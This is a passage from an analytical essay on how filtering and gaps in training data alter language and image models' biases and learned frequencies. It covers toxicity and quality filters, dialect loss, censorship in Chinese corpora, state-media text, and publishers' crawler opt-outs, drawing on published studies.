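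The model may also have amplified the loss. GLIDE can use a technique called guidance, which makes pictures fit their captions more closely but reduces their variety. *GLIDE* (2021) reports that guidance amplified the biases of another filtered version of the model, trained on data from which OpenAI had removed pictures of people. (That model's biases showed up in objects: asked for "toys for girls", it drew more pink toys and stuffed animals than for "toys for boys".)

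In an idealised calculation, guidance of strength 3 cubes the odds of a woman among pictures that fit the caption, then divides by the square of the odds among all pictures. If the filter multiplied both odds by 0.915, the result would also be multiplied by 0.915, so guidance would not amplify the loss. It magnifies only losses particular to chief executives. To produce the fall from 30% to 3% with guidance, the filter would need to keep pictures of women chief executives at about 39% of the rate for men, rather than the 7% needed without guidance.

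That is still a large loss, so the contrast may have been less stark than it looked. OpenAI describes its first comparisons of the two models' pictures as anecdotal, and a small batch could exaggerate the difference. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the filter changed the ratio, but it doesn't establish by how much.

A model can also seem to amplify a bias in its training data because its prompts are worded differently from the training captions. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied this in Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose training data is public. Women appeared in 25% of the training pictures for "engineer" but only 10% of the generated ones. Captions often mention gender when it is unexpected, as in "female mechanic", but the prompts didn't mention it. Among training pictures whose captions gave no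 gender, women made up 10% of engineers, the same as in the model's output.

Seshadri and colleagues found that, across 62 occupations, generated pictures were on average 12.57 percentage points further from an even gender split than the training pictures. The gap fell to 8.66 points when they left captions that mentioned gender out of the comparison, and to 4.35 when they compared only the captions most similar to the prompts. When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, the gap was 0.68 points.

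This can't by itself explain why the two GLIDE models differed, since both received the same prompt, but it suggests that OpenAI was counting the wrong captions. A model given "a ceo" draws mostly on pictures with captions like "a ceo", which contain neither "woman" nor "man". OpenAI would have had to count the women in those pictures before and after filtering to find out how filtering affected the results for that prompt.

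Over a wider range of words, image models do seem to follow the proportions in their data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) automatically labelled the apparent gender of people in a public set of about 400 million captioned pictures. For more than 2,000 words such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they compared the share of women in the matching training pictures with the share in pictures from Stable Diffusion, which had learned from similar data. A straight-line fit explained about 64% of the variation between words. For a CLIP model, the fit explained between 57% and 71%, depending on the test pictures. The remaining variation may come from indirect associations in the data or from amplification by the model. A good fit also doesn't rule out amplification, because the line can be steeper than one-to-one.

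Quality filters may affect such associations too. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly 131 CLIP models associated social groups, and things like flowers and insects, with pleasant or unpleasant concepts. The choice of training dataset predicted the strength of these associations better than the model's design did, and datasets built with sophisticated filters tended to produce stronger ones. The datasets differed in more than their filters, so the filters may not be the cause. But developers had tuned those filters to improve accuracy on standard tests, and apparently no one had checked what else the filters changed.

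### How often things happen and how often people write about them

OpenAI used the unfiltered data as its standard, which makes sense for isolating the effect of a filter. But unfiltered data is a poor standard for judging whether a model's picture of the world is accurate, because people don't write about things in proportion to how often they happen.

Gordon and Van Durme named this problem reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times, "hugged" 610,000 times and "blinked" 391,000 times. The phrase "won the race" appeared more than six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners. They also compared mentions of crashes with the number of crashes in the United States in 2006. The last column of the table gives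 the ratio.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The web text covers more than one year and one country, so the ratios are rough. Even so, a plane crash gets thousands of times as much attention as a motorcycle crash.

Gordon and Van Durme trace reporting bias to two habits. People leave out what their readers already know, so they mention it when a man has one leg but not when he has two. They also write about what interests them, however rare it is. The bias varies by genre, since sports pages and business papers over-report different things. A filter that removes more of one genre than another will therefore change the corpus's reporting bias, even if it doesn't select text by the events described.

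Reporting is a selection rule of its own, which acts before any developer's filter. The odds formula applies to it in the same way:

odds in the filtered corpus = odds in the world × (reporting rate of the thing / reporting rate of the alternatives) × (retention rate of the thing / retention rate of the alternatives)

If people over-report something by a factor of ten, a filter that keeps it at a tenth of the rate it keeps everything else will make its frequency in the corpus match its frequency in the world. If people under-report it, removing it at a higher rate than other content widens the gap between the two. So knowing that a filter changed a frequency isn't enough to tell whether the model's estimate got better or worse.

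### Whether language models' estimates follow the corpus

Early tests found that language models inherit reporting bias but don't copy it exactly. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) found that models were better than raw corpus counts at estimating the frequency of common things that people seldom mention. But the models also overestimated the frequency of very rare things, which made the bias in the corpus worse.

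Colour is a convenient test because most people agree on the colour of a banana but rarely state it. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that texts name a colour less often for objects with one typical colour than for objects that come in several. Language models' predictions about colour matched this skewed text more closely than they matched human perception. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues tested much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, on the typical colours of objects in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022). These models showed less of the bias that smaller ones had amplified.

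A large model can estimate how common things are partly because text contains better evidence than raw counts of how often they are mentioned. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and that "the tree had no branches" is worth writing only if trees usually have them. Text also contains statistics, so a model that has read a million murder stories and one mortality table can still give the figure from the table when someone asks.

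A model learns two kinds of rate, the one it gives when asked and the one implied by the probabilities it assigns to different continuations. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) warns against treating these probabilities as estimates of how likely events are. They would match the likelihood of events only if the training data consisted entirely of accurate reports, in the proportions in which the events occur.

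In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) compared models' estimates with ten large sets of US statistics, on subjects including health, drug use, income and arrests. In one version of the test, a model answered questions such as "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?", and the researchers took the probability it gave to "yes" as its implied rate. In the other, they asked the model for the probability directly. A score of 0 meant the model did no better than a simple guess, and 100 meant its answers were statistically indistinguishable from the real figures.

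On the simpler questions, the best average score was 22 for implied rates and 41 for stated ones. On questions that combined several characteristics, such as age and sex, the best scores were 17 and 33. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open-weight models on a selection of the harder questions, but they still scored poorly. Always answering with the national average would have earned 46 points on that selection. Plečko and colleagues note that if they had set the zero point at that rule's score, every model would have scored close to 0.

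Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the scores don't show how accurate current models are. The gap between stated and implied rates is more relevant to filtering, since it suggests that a model can have learned a rate that its word probabilities don't reflect. The study can't show where the errors came from, because it compared the models with real-world rates and not with their training text. The models did best on arrests, census questions, degrees and occupations, and the exact tables for three of these four were available online. But Plečko and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorised the tables and found none.

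Other tests connect estimates to the amount of coverage. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) found that two models' behaviour in forecasting armed conflicts correlated with how much media attention each conflict received, and attributes this to the models' exposure in training. This is plausible, but well-covered wars differ from neglected ones in other ways, and the study had no access to the training data. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) found that models don't reliably give improbable events a higher probability than impossible ones when the test separates possibility from how typical an event is and how closely its words relate to the context. Texts seldom describe either kind of event, so how often they appear does little to help a model distinguish them.

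None of these tests compared language models trained with and without a filter, but they suggest that filtering would affect the rates implied by a model's writing more than the rates it states when asked. A model trained on text with few murders would probably write stories and examples with few murders. It could still give the correct murder rate if the filter had left the statistics in.

### Correcting a rate by deleting text

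Suppose that murder accounts for 25% of the deaths people write about and 1% of the deaths that occur. A developer has 100,000 texts, each about one death, and 25,000 of them are about murders. Each murder is the subject of five texts, so the texts cover 5,000 murders. A filter deletes murder texts at random and leaves the other 75,000 texts alone.

| Murder texts deleted | Murder texts left | Murder's share of deaths in the corpus | Murders with at least one text left |
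|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25,000 | 25% | 100% |
| 50% | 12,500 | 14% | 97% |
| 90% | 2,500 | 3.2% | 41% |
| 97% | 750 | 1.0% | 14% |
| 99% | 250 | 0.3% | 5% |

Deleting 97% of the murder texts gives the model the right base rate. It also removes all mention of six out of every seven murders from the corpus, along with whatever the deleted texts contained about motives, methods, investigations and trials. The model would know how common murder is but very little else about it.

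The correct rate is also easy to miss. Deleting 90% leaves the share three times too high, and deleting 99% leaves it three times too low. Developers set the thresholds of safety filters to catch harmful text, not to match how often things happen, so a filter would produce the true rate only by luck.

Even then, the rate would be right only on average. Suppose half of the 100,000 texts are news stories, 49% of them about murder, and the other half are medical texts, in which murder has its correct share of 1%. After the filter deletes 97% of the murder texts, murder makes up about 2.8% of the deaths in the news stories and 0.03% of those in the medical texts. The model would still overestimate murder when it writes like a journalist, and would now greatly underestimate it when it writes like a doctor.

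Real filters don't delete text at random. If a gore filter left mostly poisonings among the murders in the training data, the model could still estimate the overall murder rate correctly but wrongly learn that poison is the usual method.

Weighting is a less destructive way to correct the rate. Instead of deleting 97% of the murder texts, the developer could keep all 25,000 and count each one at about 3% of its normal weight in training. The learned share would again be 1%, and the model would still see every case. OpenAI did the reverse for DALL·E 2, giving larger weights to under-represented material. Weighting suits material that is merely too common, but not instructions for making a weapon, which the developer doesn't want the model to see at any weight.

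It is unclear how much a model would learn from texts that count for so little. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) offers a rough comparison from medicine. It found that models were more accurate on clinical abbreviations that appeared more often in their training data, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.72. The models' knowledge depended on these frequencies even where they didn't match how often the abbreviations appear in real hospital notes. Larger models were still fairly accurate on abbreviations with relatively few examples. They might likewise learn more than small models from murder texts that each count for 3%, though a rare text at full weight is not quite the same as a common one at low weight.

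## Harmless text that is deleted with the harmful

Filters identify harmful text by features such as particular words, which also occur in harmless text. A filter that removes every document containing a certain slur will delete an abusive post, but also a court report that quotes the post, a linguist's article about the word, and a conversation between people who have reclaimed it. Harmless text that resembles harmful text therefore makes up a smaller share of the corpus after filtering.

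Stranisci and Hardmeier ran two word lists over samples of Common Crawl. One was a refined version of Hatebase, a lexicon of hate speech. Its most frequent matches included "slave" and "married to", so it could flag a history of the cotton trade or a wedding announcement.

The word list used to filter C4 was meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions, where a false positive does almost no harm. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version built without the list and found that the list had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents. They sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual, while others were about medicine, science, law or politics. The clusters reflect subject more than tone, so some documents in the other clusters may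 still have been offensive.

### Dialects

Dodge and colleagues also labelled each document with its most likely dialect, using a model trained on 60 million tweets and census data about the places they came from. The C4 list removed 42% of the documents labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English.

These labels are unreliable. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers of African American English to read texts that the same model had picked out of C4. The readers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the model gave a 50–60% probability of being in the dialect, but in only 23% of those to which it gave more than 90%. Many of the mislabelled texts were lists of search terms and artists' names. The 42% therefore applies to pages with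 vocabulary that the model associates with African Americans, and the loss of text in the dialect itself could be higher or lower.

Some of the dialect seems to be lost. Deas and colleagues used a separate classifier to look for 17 grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", and all of them became less frequent after filtering with the C4 list. Their order of frequency also changed, and the missing "is" was no longer the most common. A model trained on C4 would therefore have fewer examples of the dialect and would learn a different pattern of usage from them.

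Documents labelled African American English made up only 0.11% of the corpus before the C4 list was applied and 0.07% after, so the list is not the main reason the dialect is scarce. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than filtering, since some sources, such as transcripts of natural speech, are seldom available online.

In a test of 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality, 13 gave lower average scores to texts labelled African American English than to an equal number labelled White Mainstream English. The scores show which texts a developer would delete first, but not how many, because that depends on the threshold.

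*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why toxicity classifiers behave this way. Annotators who don't know the dialect mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse is aimed at minorities, so words for minorities are unusually common in toxic comments. The second problem would remain even if every label were correct. If a word occurs in 3% of toxic comments and 1% of harmless ones, its presence triples the odds that a comment is toxic. In a short text with little other evidence, that may be enough to push the score over the threshold.

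### Mentions of women and minorities

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested how often five filters, a mix of word lists and toxicity classifiers, remove mentions of named people. Each of their samples contained about 128,000 mentions, and they grouped the people by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin. Every filter removed mentions of women at least as often as mentions of men of the same origin. The C4 word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men.

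Among the Western women whose mentions these filters removed, the most common occupation was "pornographic actor". Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text isn't necessarily bad. Applying the C4 list also reduced women's share of mentions only slightly, from 21.5% to 21.2%.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, looked at words for groups as well as names. Their audit, published in June, took 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl and ran four filters on the sentences that mentioned a gender or a region of origin. Two of the filters were the C4 list, which mainly contains sexual words, and Hatebase. The others were the toxicity classifier used for Dolma, an open corpus, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The table gives the share of sentences each filter flagged. ("Cisgender" means not transgender.)

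| Filter | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that filters disproportionately flag text about transgender people and women. For transgender people, only the results from the C4 list support this. Hatebase flagged text about them less often than text about cisgender people, which they attribute to a lack of transgender-related vocabulary in its list of slurs. If so, Hatebase would also miss abuse that uses such vocabulary.

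According to the paper, these percentages describe sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so they are not deletion rates. Suppose the filters together flag 10 of 1,000 sentences about transgender people and 100 of 1,000 about cisgender people, and the C4 list flags 8 of the 10 and 50 of the 100. Its rates among flagged sentences would be 80% and 50%, but its rates among all sentences would be 0.8% and 5%. Even this reading doesn't quite fit the table. If every sentence had set off at least one filter, each column would add up to at least 100%, but the cisgender column adds up to only 77%. The audit is therefore weak evidence about how much text on each group a developer would lose.

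Its regional results are weaker still. The C4 list flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central America, while the Dolma classifier flagged 8.1%. But the regional sample had fewer than 10,000 sentences across 17 regions, seven of which had too few to analyse. A rate so close to 100% might come from a few sites that repeat similar text.

Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove them. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged. One of these, flagged by the Dolma classifier, describes someone scraping a little skin off a wart to examine it. The students agreed on 85% of the sentences, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample deliberately included many sentences that the automated systems disagreed on, so the 88.5% doesn't estimate the error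 rate for flagged text in general. The students also judged single sentences, whereas the C4 list deletes a whole page if it contains one listed word.

Dodge and colleagues got a very different result when they read removed documents themselves. Of 22 sets of identity terms, those for sexual orientation were the most strongly associated with removal by the C4 list. In a random sample of removed documents, only 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The two studies used different samples and asked different questions. A reader may find a text sexual and still see no reason to delete it. The number of mistaken deletions depends partly on what the developer wanted to delete.

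### Whose writing passes as high quality

Quality filters delete much more text than toxicity filters, so they can change the mix of people in a corpus more, even though they don't target any group. One of the quality filters that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested compared pages with text that Reddit users had linked to. It removed 45% of mentions of Western men and 33% of mentions of Western women. This would raise women's share of mentions in their samples from 21.5% to 24.7%, while the C4 list would lower it by about a tenth as much. An audit of the toxicity filter alone would therefore misjudge the combined effect of the two filters on women's share.

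The same filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful, so filtering for quality this way would make the corpus slightly more toxic.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. School newspapers suit this test because the writers are all students doing roughly the same job. But the sample included only schools that used a particular website template, and the data on wealth and education described the school's area rather than the writer.

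Subject and style also affected the filter's scores. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food, other things being equal. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9. The scores didn't match other measures of quality, such as the factual reliability of news sources or literary awards. The filter had learned to recognise text resembling Wikipedia, books and popular links, so an accurate article about the school canteen could score low.

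*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studied 10.3 million websites that have a page where the owners describe themselves. It tested six quality filters and four language detectors, in most cases removing the lowest-scoring tenth of pages. A filter unrelated to occupation would have removed about 10% of each occupation's pages. The study's copy of GPT-3's filter removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents' pages, but tended to give high scores to the pages of news correspondents and game developers.

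A website's subject generally affected how the filters scored it more than who wrote it or where they lived. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower on five of the quality filters, but the relationship was small. Nearly all the filters kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, and a country's scores had no significant relationship with its GDP, which suggests that the filters did not simply favour the powerful.

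Location did matter for the language detectors, which are meant to remove text that isn't in English. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. All four detectors gave Asian pages the lowest scores, even after Lucy and colleagues accounted for subject. Some of these pages contained a second language, but the detectors also misclassified English passages full of unfamiliar names of people, places and products.

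### From fewer documents to a worse model

The audits described so far examined data, not the models trained on it. Dodge and colleagues nevertheless write that models will perform poorly on text from and about minorities as a "direct consequence" of the deletions. This doesn't necessarily follow, because a model may learn enough from the remaining text, and the deleted text may have portrayed minorities worse than the remaining text does.

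Suppose that 1,000 pages mention lesbians and 600 of them are pornographic or abusive. A filter deletes 500 pages, of which 22% are harmless, the same proportion as in the sample that Dodge and colleagues read. This removes 390 pornographic or abusive pages and 110 harmless ones, leaving 210 harmful and 290 harmless. The harmless share rises from 40% to 58%. A model trained on the remaining pages would be less likely to associate lesbians with pornography, but it would have lost more than a quarter of the harmless pages. If fewer than 22% of the original pages had been harmless, the same deletions would have lowered the harmless share. Dodge and colleagues don't report the original proportion, so we can't tell from their sample whether the harmless share rose or fell in C4.

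How the remaining text portrays a group may matter more than how much of it there is. Dodge and colleagues tested a question-answering model trained on C4. They gave it pairs of ethnicities and asked, for example, which person was a bad driver. The model tended to associate "Jewish" with positive answers and "Arab" with negative ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in articles from the New York Times and absent in those from Al Jazeera. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation. If the text did cause the model's bias, a filter's effect would depend on which sources it removed.

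Having more text in a dialect doesn't guarantee a good picture of its speakers. Readers thought that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found features of African American English were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. The readers also rated about a quarter of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes, and the share was higher without filtering by the C4 list. But they disagreed so much about which texts reinforced stereotypes that the difference is weak evidence that the list helped.

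In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues tested how filtering training data affects a model. They trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and on three filtered versions of it, which kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents after text with high Perspective scores was removed. They then measured each model's loss, the average penalty per token when predicting new text.

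The model trained on unfiltered C4 predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. Filtering raised the loss for both, but more for women. Of the ethnic groups tested, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. The loss was already higher for tweets in African American English than for tweets in White-aligned English, and filtering increased the difference.

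Welbl and colleagues didn't train a model on a randomly reduced corpus, so having less data may explain part of the damage. This is plausible for African American English, which was already rare in C4, but less so for the actors, because the unfiltered model predicted both groups equally well and there is no obvious reason a random loss of data would affect women more. The thresholds were also strict. All three were 0.2 or below, while the lowest Longpre and colleagues tried with the same classifier was 0.3. A milder filter would probably do less damage, and a larger model might be less affected.

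Loss is also a poor measure of how often a model would mention a group. Suppose a filter makes texts about actresses 100 times rarer, and the model learns the new frequency but is otherwise unchanged. Each of those texts becomes 100 times less likely, which raises the loss on a 100-token text by only ln(100)/100, or about 0.046 per token. Welbl and colleagues prove a similar general limit for filters that screen a model's output, and warn that a small difference in loss doesn't rule out a strong bias. Their measurements are therefore better evidence that filtered models became worse at predicting text about these groups than that the models would write about the groups less often.

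Xu and colleagues found similar damage in GPT-2, but they altered the model after pretraining instead of filtering its corpus. With one method, perplexity (a measure of prediction error that grows exponentially with loss) rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on harmless tweets mentioning minorities. They also prompted the models with the first halves of paired tweets that had the same meaning but were in different dialects. When the prompt was in African American English, the altered models strayed from the topic more often than the original GPT-2.

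Some evidence about regions comes from models that learn from both pictures and text. *FineVision* (2025) cites experiments in which keeping only English captions made a model worse at understanding other cultures and at handling material from poorer groups, while raising its scores on Western-centred tests. A developer who relied on those tests would have missed the losses.

Welbl and colleagues also had people rate the toxicity of what their models wrote in response to tweets in the two dialects. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating fell from 0.11 without filtering to 0.02 with the strictest filter for African American English, and from 0.10 to 0.04 for White-aligned English. There were only 100 samples per model and dialect, so the difference between the dialects may be due to chance. But the strictest filter seems to have made the model less abusive towards people writing in African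 American English, though it also made the model worse at predicting their writing.

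## Gaps left by censorship, publishers' opt-outs and date limits

Text can go missing before any developer filters it. Governments censor it, publishers tell crawlers (programs that collect web pages) not to copy it, and some researchers train models only on text from before a chosen year. These are not safety filters, but each removes text by a rule that is not given to the model. Researchers can sometimes compare the remaining text with text the rule didn't apply to.

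### Two Chinese encyclopedias

China has blocked all of Chinese-language Wikipedia since May 2015. Readers in mainland China mostly use Baidu Baike, which in 2019 was 16 times as large as Chinese-language Wikipedia. Baidu reviews every edit before publishing it, makes editors register under their real names, and accepts only government media as sources on sensitive subjects such as national leaders. Yang and Roberts (2021) report in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* that the site returned an error when they tried to create an entry on the "June Fourth Movement", the protests of 1989.

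Yang and Roberts compared two sets of word vectors, one trained on Baike and the other on Wikipedia, which other researchers had produced by the same method. A word vector is a list of numbers, here 300 of them, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. Yang and Roberts measured whether the words for a concept lay closer to positive or to negative words, using two word lists. One list set words like "stability" and "prosperity" against words like "chaos" and "decline", as Chinese propaganda does when it contrasts China with Western democracies. The other was a general dictionary of praise and criticism. In the table, a negative number means that Baike's vectors are less favourable than Wikipedia's. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

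| Concept | Propaganda word list | General word list |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Collective action, such as protests | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| People the party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

The sign of the result in the last row depends on the word list. Yang and Roberts think this is because Baike has so little text about these people. They looked up 18 of them, and for two-thirds, Wikipedia had more pages linking to the person, despite being far smaller. If that explanation is right, deleting nearly everything about a dissident leaves a model with no stable association rather than a negative one. The method also can't measure complete deletion, because a word that is absent from either encyclopedia has no vector to compare. Six of the chosen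 words were excluded for this reason.

Yang and Roberts then used the vectors to build classifiers that label news headlines as positive or negative. They trained the classifiers on the same few thousand general headlines and tested them on about 12,600 headlines containing the political words. The most accurate type of classifier was right 82.8% of the time with Baike's vectors and 81.6% with Wikipedia's, so accuracy alone would not have revealed a problem. But with Baike's vectors, all three types of classifier rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively than with Wikipedia's, and headlines about people the party praises more positively. In one headline, Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, wished Hong Kong the same democracy that Taiwan has. A classifier with Baike's vectors labelled it negative, though the human label was positive. For headlines about freedom,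 the gap was about a third as large with the most accurate type of classifier as with the simplest. Ratings of headlines about surveillance and social control did not clearly differ.

Yang and Roberts acknowledge that the comparison can't isolate the effect of censorship. The two encyclopedias have different editors and sizes, and the block has weakened Wikipedia by driving away contributors. Baidu's sourcing rule also means that Baike has gained official text as well as lost critical text.

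### Deleting one side and adding to the other

Deleting texts from a corpus can produce the same proportions as adding texts to it. Suppose a corpus has 100 texts that criticise a government and 100 that praise it. If a censor deletes 80 of the critical texts, the ratio of criticism to praise becomes 20 to 100, or 1 to 5. If a propaganda office instead publishes 400 more favourable texts, the ratio becomes 100 to 500, also 1 to 5. A model that matched the corpus would write criticism equally rarely in either case.

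But the second corpus still contains all 100 critical texts, so the model could probably still explain the criticism if asked. A developer who recognised the added texts could also delete them or give them less weight, but could not restore the 80 missing texts from what remains in the first corpus. Deletion can also reduce the other side's share to zero, which adding text can never do.

The best experimental evidence is about adding content to training data rather than removing it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 199,000 articles from an app that teaches official ideology. They found long passages matching these articles in 3.1 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus. Those documents made up 1.64% of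 the Chinese part, and there were about 41 times as many of them as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share with matches ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a filter that blocked those sites would miss most of the copies.

To test how scripted news affects a model, researchers took Llama 2, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters and little Chinese in its training data, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of other Chinese web text. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of cases. The other two sets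 also made answers more favourable, but by less, so some of the shift comes from Chinese text in general and some from the scripts. After 64,000 articles, the model trained on scripted news answered that China is not an autocracy, while the one trained on random web text still answered that it is.

This shows that added text can shift a model's answers. It doesn't show what deletion does, since nobody removed any text. Extra training at the end may also affect a model more than the same text mixed into a long first training run. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of their experiments can reproduce a model trained in a world without state control of the media.

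The evidence for commercial models is limited to comparisons between languages. Nine assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question about Chinese politics, one prompted in Chinese and one in English, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time. Across 37 countries, each with at least 70% of its language's speakers, the less free the press was, the more answers in the local language tended to favour the government compared with answers in English. Messing, one of the co-authors, has since repeated the main audits on newer models and reports a correlation with press freedom of −0.89. Countries with a freer press also tend to be wealthier and to have more text online in their languages, so the correlation alone can't establish the cause.

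Another comparison keeps the language the same and varies the script. Mainland China uses Simplified Chinese characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use Traditional ones. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, gave seven models the same "Tell me about [subject]" requests in both scripts. The subjects included censored keywords and political prisoners, with 491 ordinary nouns as a control. When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, ChatGPT mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people, but when asked in Traditional characters, it described camps and genocide.

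Across all the subjects, the results were less consistent. Four of the seven models gave significantly more neutral answers in Simplified characters. Four gave more answers that resembled censored text, according to a classifier trained to tell Baike from Wikipedia, but only two models were in both groups. The models also refused more requests in Traditional characters than in Simplified ones, which censored training text doesn't easily explain. The design removes differences in grammar and translation, but it doesn't show whether the Simplified text lacks criticism or has extra praise.

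Some developers now filter training data to correct for censorship. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed Russian state propaganda from its training data. They argue that Russian law has suppressed one side of some debates, such as the one on gay rights, so the Russian web over-represents the state's position. Deleting some of the text that supports this position can bring the balance of views closer to what it would have been without censorship. However, the training data would then contain less information about the state's position, and it would still lack what people were too afraid to write.

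### Sites that refuse crawlers

Website owners can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which pages particular crawlers should not visit, but compliance is voluntary. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) studied 14,000 web domains behind three open corpora (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma). In mid-2023, about 1% of the corpora's tokens came from sites that fully barred at least one crawler belonging to an AI developer or web archive. By April 2024, the figure was 5–7%. Over the same period, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% among the largest sites, and from 3% to nearly 45% among news sites in that group.

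Website owners also restrict some AI companies more than others. Of the tokens from C4's largest sites, 25.9% came from sites that barred OpenAI's crawlers and 9.8% from sites that barred Google's AI crawler. Two developers who obeyed these restrictions would therefore have different gaps in their data.

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested the effect of opt-outs with matched models of 1.5 billion parameters. They trained one on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, and another on the same corpus without the sites that barred AI crawlers in January 2025, which removed 8% of the tokens. The mix of topics hardly changed, though the filtered corpus had somewhat less news and science and more text from personal blogs.

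On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the full model averaged 42.5% and the filtered one 42.8%. Fan and colleagues then trained a third model without the sites of 1,158 news publishers, whether or not those publishers had opted out, and it scored 42.6%. Removing the news sites did not lower scores even on questions about political claims and recent changes to Wikipedia.

One reason is that other sites republish the news. Removing the opted-out sites reduced the share of documents containing a long passage from the New York Times only from 0.354% to 0.267%. The filtered model was still worse on facts from tables and lists and on false claims that people had written to fool language models. It also did slightly worse on questions drawn from New York Times articles, scoring 27.5% against the unfiltered model's 28.9%.

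Opt-outs also reduced medical knowledge, at least in a model trained for longer. Fan and colleagues took a filtered model that had already seen 1.6 trillion tokens and continued its training with or without the medical sites that had opted out. Restoring these sites raised its score from 61.4% to 63.0% on biomedical research questions, and from 44.5% to 46.9% on a set of health and science claims. Restoring news sites didn't help on questions based on Reuters articles. These differences are small and apparently come from single runs. The filtered model did better by more than five points on one of the ten general tests, probably by chance.

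The developers of Apertus, an open model, applied opt-outs retroactively to their whole web corpus. *Apertus* (2025) reports that English lost more tokens than the other languages. Opt-outs may therefore change the balance between languages as well as between sites.

### Reliable and unreliable sources

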